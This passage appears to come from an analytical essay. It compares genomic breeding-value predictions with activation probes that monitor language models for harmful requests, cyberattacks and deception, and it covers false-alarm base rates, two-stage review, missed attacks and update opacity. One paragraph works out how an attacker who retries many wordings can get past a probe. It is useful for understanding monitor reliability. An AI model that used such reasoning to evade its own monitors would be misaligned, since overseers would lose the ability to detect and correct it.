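Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions with serious consequences for people should be made with models that people can read. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Florida.

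The complexity of COMPAS also creates new sources of error. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

She adds that readable models can end up more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped the team find problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions significantly.

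Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. GBLUP could be allowed even under the ban. Its formula is public, but nobody can take in a sum of 50,000 small effects. A model limited to the largest apparent effects would be easier to read, but in the 2001 simulation by Meuwissen and colleagues it was less than half as accurate. For probes, the weaker rule would already have been useful, because comparing a probe with simple word counts can show developers that it may have learned little more than wording.

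In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave nearly the opposite advice, to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works. On a letter-recognition test, a forest of many trees, too complex for anyone to follow, had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 12.4% for a single readable decision tree. Rudin's claim that accuracy and readability seldom conflict is mainly about data with meaningful features, such as age and past offences. Single activations rarely have such a meaning, so her evidence doesn't settle whether the claim holds for probes.

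Breiman also doubted that a readable formula reveals the mechanism. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting equations may predict almost equally well but differ in which variables appear to matter. Marker effects have the same ambiguity. But his observation also gives Rudin's position some support, since one of many equally good models may be simple enough to read.

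Part of the disagreement disappears once the purpose is clear. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, divides a model's expected squared error into three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the error that even a perfect model would make. Bias comes from getting the relationship wrong, and variance comes from estimating it from a limited sample. Someone who wants an explanation tries to minimise bias, while someone who wants predictions minimises the total error and may do better with a model that is wrong but easier to estimate. GBLUP, which assumes similar marker effects, is one example. Shmueli still thinks prediction can help explanation, because a causal theory that predicts much worse than the best predictive model has probably left something out.

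Understanding a model also doesn't establish that its answers are right. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) separates what a model computes from whether its output matches the world. The toxicity probe in the previous section responded largely to insults and swear words. A user who knows this still needs labelled examples to find out how often the probe is right.

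### The assumptions behind polygenic scores

Polygenic scores rely on simplifications that may be harmless for some purposes but not others. Serpico (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, examines three: that the effects of variants add up, that genetic risk follows a normal distribution, and that single-letter variants are the right genetic causes to study. He argues that early geneticists had good practical reasons for such simplifications, but medicine now uses the resulting models for more demanding purposes.

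Adding up genetic effects is little problem for a breeder, because breeding values are additive by definition, but it may be a bigger one for a patient. Serpico cites studies in which polygenic scores for obesity explained different amounts of variation depending on how much people smoked, exercised or consumed sugar, differences that a single additive score does not show.

His doubts about single-letter variants are less convincing as an objection to prediction. He sees no clear reason why a score should predict well if these variants are not the relevant causes, but they can be correlated with causal variants of any kind through linkage disequilibrium.

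Serpico accepts that causes may not matter for prediction in animal breeding, but he says that even nearly perfect prediction could not guide clinical decisions on its own. He is right about choosing a treatment, because a doctor can't tell from a high obesity score whether a drug or a change of diet would help a patient more. But his claim is too strong for screening. If doctors already know that a scan finds a cancer early, they can use a score to decide who gets the scan first.

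Using a genetic score to choose between embryos is riskier, because the same variants can affect several traits. Serpico cites an estimate that selecting embryos for educational attainment would raise the risk of bipolar disorder from 1% to 1.16%. A parent who looked only at how well the score predicts education would not notice this added risk.

### A ranking and an alarm

Suppose a breeder ranks a large group of calves with an accuracy of 0.6 and keeps the top 5%. If breeding values and predictions follow normal distributions and the predictions are the right size, their standard deviation is 0.6 genetic standard deviations. The top 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the average breeding value of the selected calves should be

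2.06 × 0.6 = 1.24

genetic standard deviations above the population average. With an accuracy of only 0.3, the breeder would still gain 0.62.

Each calf's true breeding value varies around its prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. A calf with a prediction of 1.24 therefore has about a 6% chance of being below average. If the breeder keeps 20 calves and their errors are independent, the error in the group's average has a standard deviation of 0.8/√20 = 0.18. The breeder can therefore be fairly confident about the group's average even when quite unsure about each calf.

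Now suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests produce these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Only about one alarm in 106 is genuine. The probe is still excellent by the usual measure, AUROC, which would be about 0.998 if its scores for harmful and harmless requests followed normal distributions of equal width. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests would also hide the problem, because 99% of the alarms would be genuine.

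In the 1970s, Breiman tried to predict dangerous ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. He had seven years of data on more than 450 weather variables, but the project failed because the final model raised too many false alarms.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if it only triggers a closer check. The probe has reduced a million requests to about 10,000, and a slower method that uses more compute can examine those. Suppose this second check confirms 90% of the genuine alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, few enough for people to review. Google's combination of a probe and a larger model uses the same principle.

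The second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the probe. For example, both might flag a harmless question about how to kill a Python process. If the check confirmed 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would have about 1,000 harmless requests to sort through. The check also can't recover the five harmful requests that the probe missed, because it never receives them.

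If a company closed accounts based on the first alarm alone, it would wrongly act on almost 10,000 harmless requests per million. The people affected could hardly test the probe themselves, so *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) puts the burden of showing that a model is reliable on its developers and the authorities that use it. When public institutions use opaque models, they may be exercising power illegitimately even if the error rate is low. A person who loses an account may also fairly ask for reasons, a concern that doesn't arise when a farmer sells a heifer.

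### Conditions for reliance

A predictor should be tested on cases that resemble those it will be used on. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a reliabilist view on which a model's reliability can be established without understanding its inner workings, but it can still be hard to show that the model will also succeed outside the test. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments. IBM promoted it as a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors.

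Differences between the training group and the group a model is used on can be hard to spot. Gianola imagines a model trained on equal numbers of AABB and aabb animals, then used on a group that also includes AaBb animals. Each allele can be equally common in both groups, even though the training group had no AaBb animals. An additive model would predict a value for AaBb animals halfway between the other two genotypes, which is wrong if one copy of A has the same effect as two.

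People should keep collecting outcomes after they start using the predictor, because a track record that stopped three years ago can't reveal an error that began last year. The outcomes must also include cases that the predictor rejected or ignored, since a company that investigates only flagged cases won't learn what it missed.

An uninterpreted predictor deserves more trust when its errors average out, as they mostly do for the breeder with 20 calves. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that in high-stakes decisions, even one false negative or false positive could be too many. An attacker can also exploit a small error rate by trying repeatedly. If a probe misses 5% of attacks and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through, someone who tries 50 wordings has a 92% chance of at least one success, although the failed attempts would raise alarms.

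Predictors need retraining as conditions change, and selecting or training on a score can itself make it less predictive. But retraining creates what Hatherley calls "update opacity", in which users can't tell how or why an update changed a system. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, because adding data sometimes reduces accuracy. Users who have learned when to trust the old version may also make more mistakes until they get used to the new one. It is therefore worth running both versions on the same recent cases before switching.

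When a score guides an intervention, someone should also check what causes the pattern it predicts from. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a neural network that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The prediction was right, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma.

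### Applying the conditions

Predictions of milk yield for young Holsteins meet these conditions well. Breeders have tested them on later animals of the same breed, new milk records arrive every year, and evaluation centres re-estimate the marker effects. Selection is an intervention, but the comparison with parent averages gives breeders good reason to think the predictions reflect causal effects of DNA. Updates are also easier to examine than in Hatherley's medical example, because when the variances are held fixed, an analyst can trace a change in a bull's GBLUP prediction to the records that caused it.

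Errors don't always average out, though. A popular young bull may have thousands of daughters, and if his breeding value is overestimated, the error affects all of them. If his prediction is 1.24 but his true breeding value is 0.44, his daughters' breeding values will on average be 0.4 genetic standard deviations lower than expected. Spreading matings across several bulls reduces this error, but adding more daughters of the same bull doesn't. Predictions for another breed deserve less trust because the animals used to test the predictor no longer match the animals it is used on. Predictions of feed efficiency also deserve less trust because few new records arrive.

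A cyberattack probe can meet most of the conditions when it serves as a first filter. Experts can label many of the requests, and developers can retrain the probe when attackers change their methods or a model update changes the activations. Because the filter only reads activations, using it requires no causal claim about the probe's weights. A developer who wanted to suppress harmful answers by editing those activations would need intervention tests like those described in the previous section.

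Missed attacks are harder to measure. In the example, five harmful requests are among the 989,906 that raised no alarm. A random sample of 10,000 of these would contain about 0.05 harmful requests on average, so reviewers would very likely find none. Developers can plant known attacks to estimate what share the probe misses, but this covers only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

Deception probes deserve less trust than genomic breeding values because researchers often can't establish whether a model was lying, even afterwards. Nobody knows how common deception is in ordinary use, so the share of alarms that are genuine is also uncertain. An alarm can still be a good reason to look at a transcript more closely.

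The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, because its value depends on a detection rate that may not hold in a new setting. In the example with harmful requests, having no alarm lowers the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 198,000. If the probe instead missed 99% of harmful cases, as Google's averaged linear probe did with attacks in long prompts, the chance would still be about 1 in 10,000.
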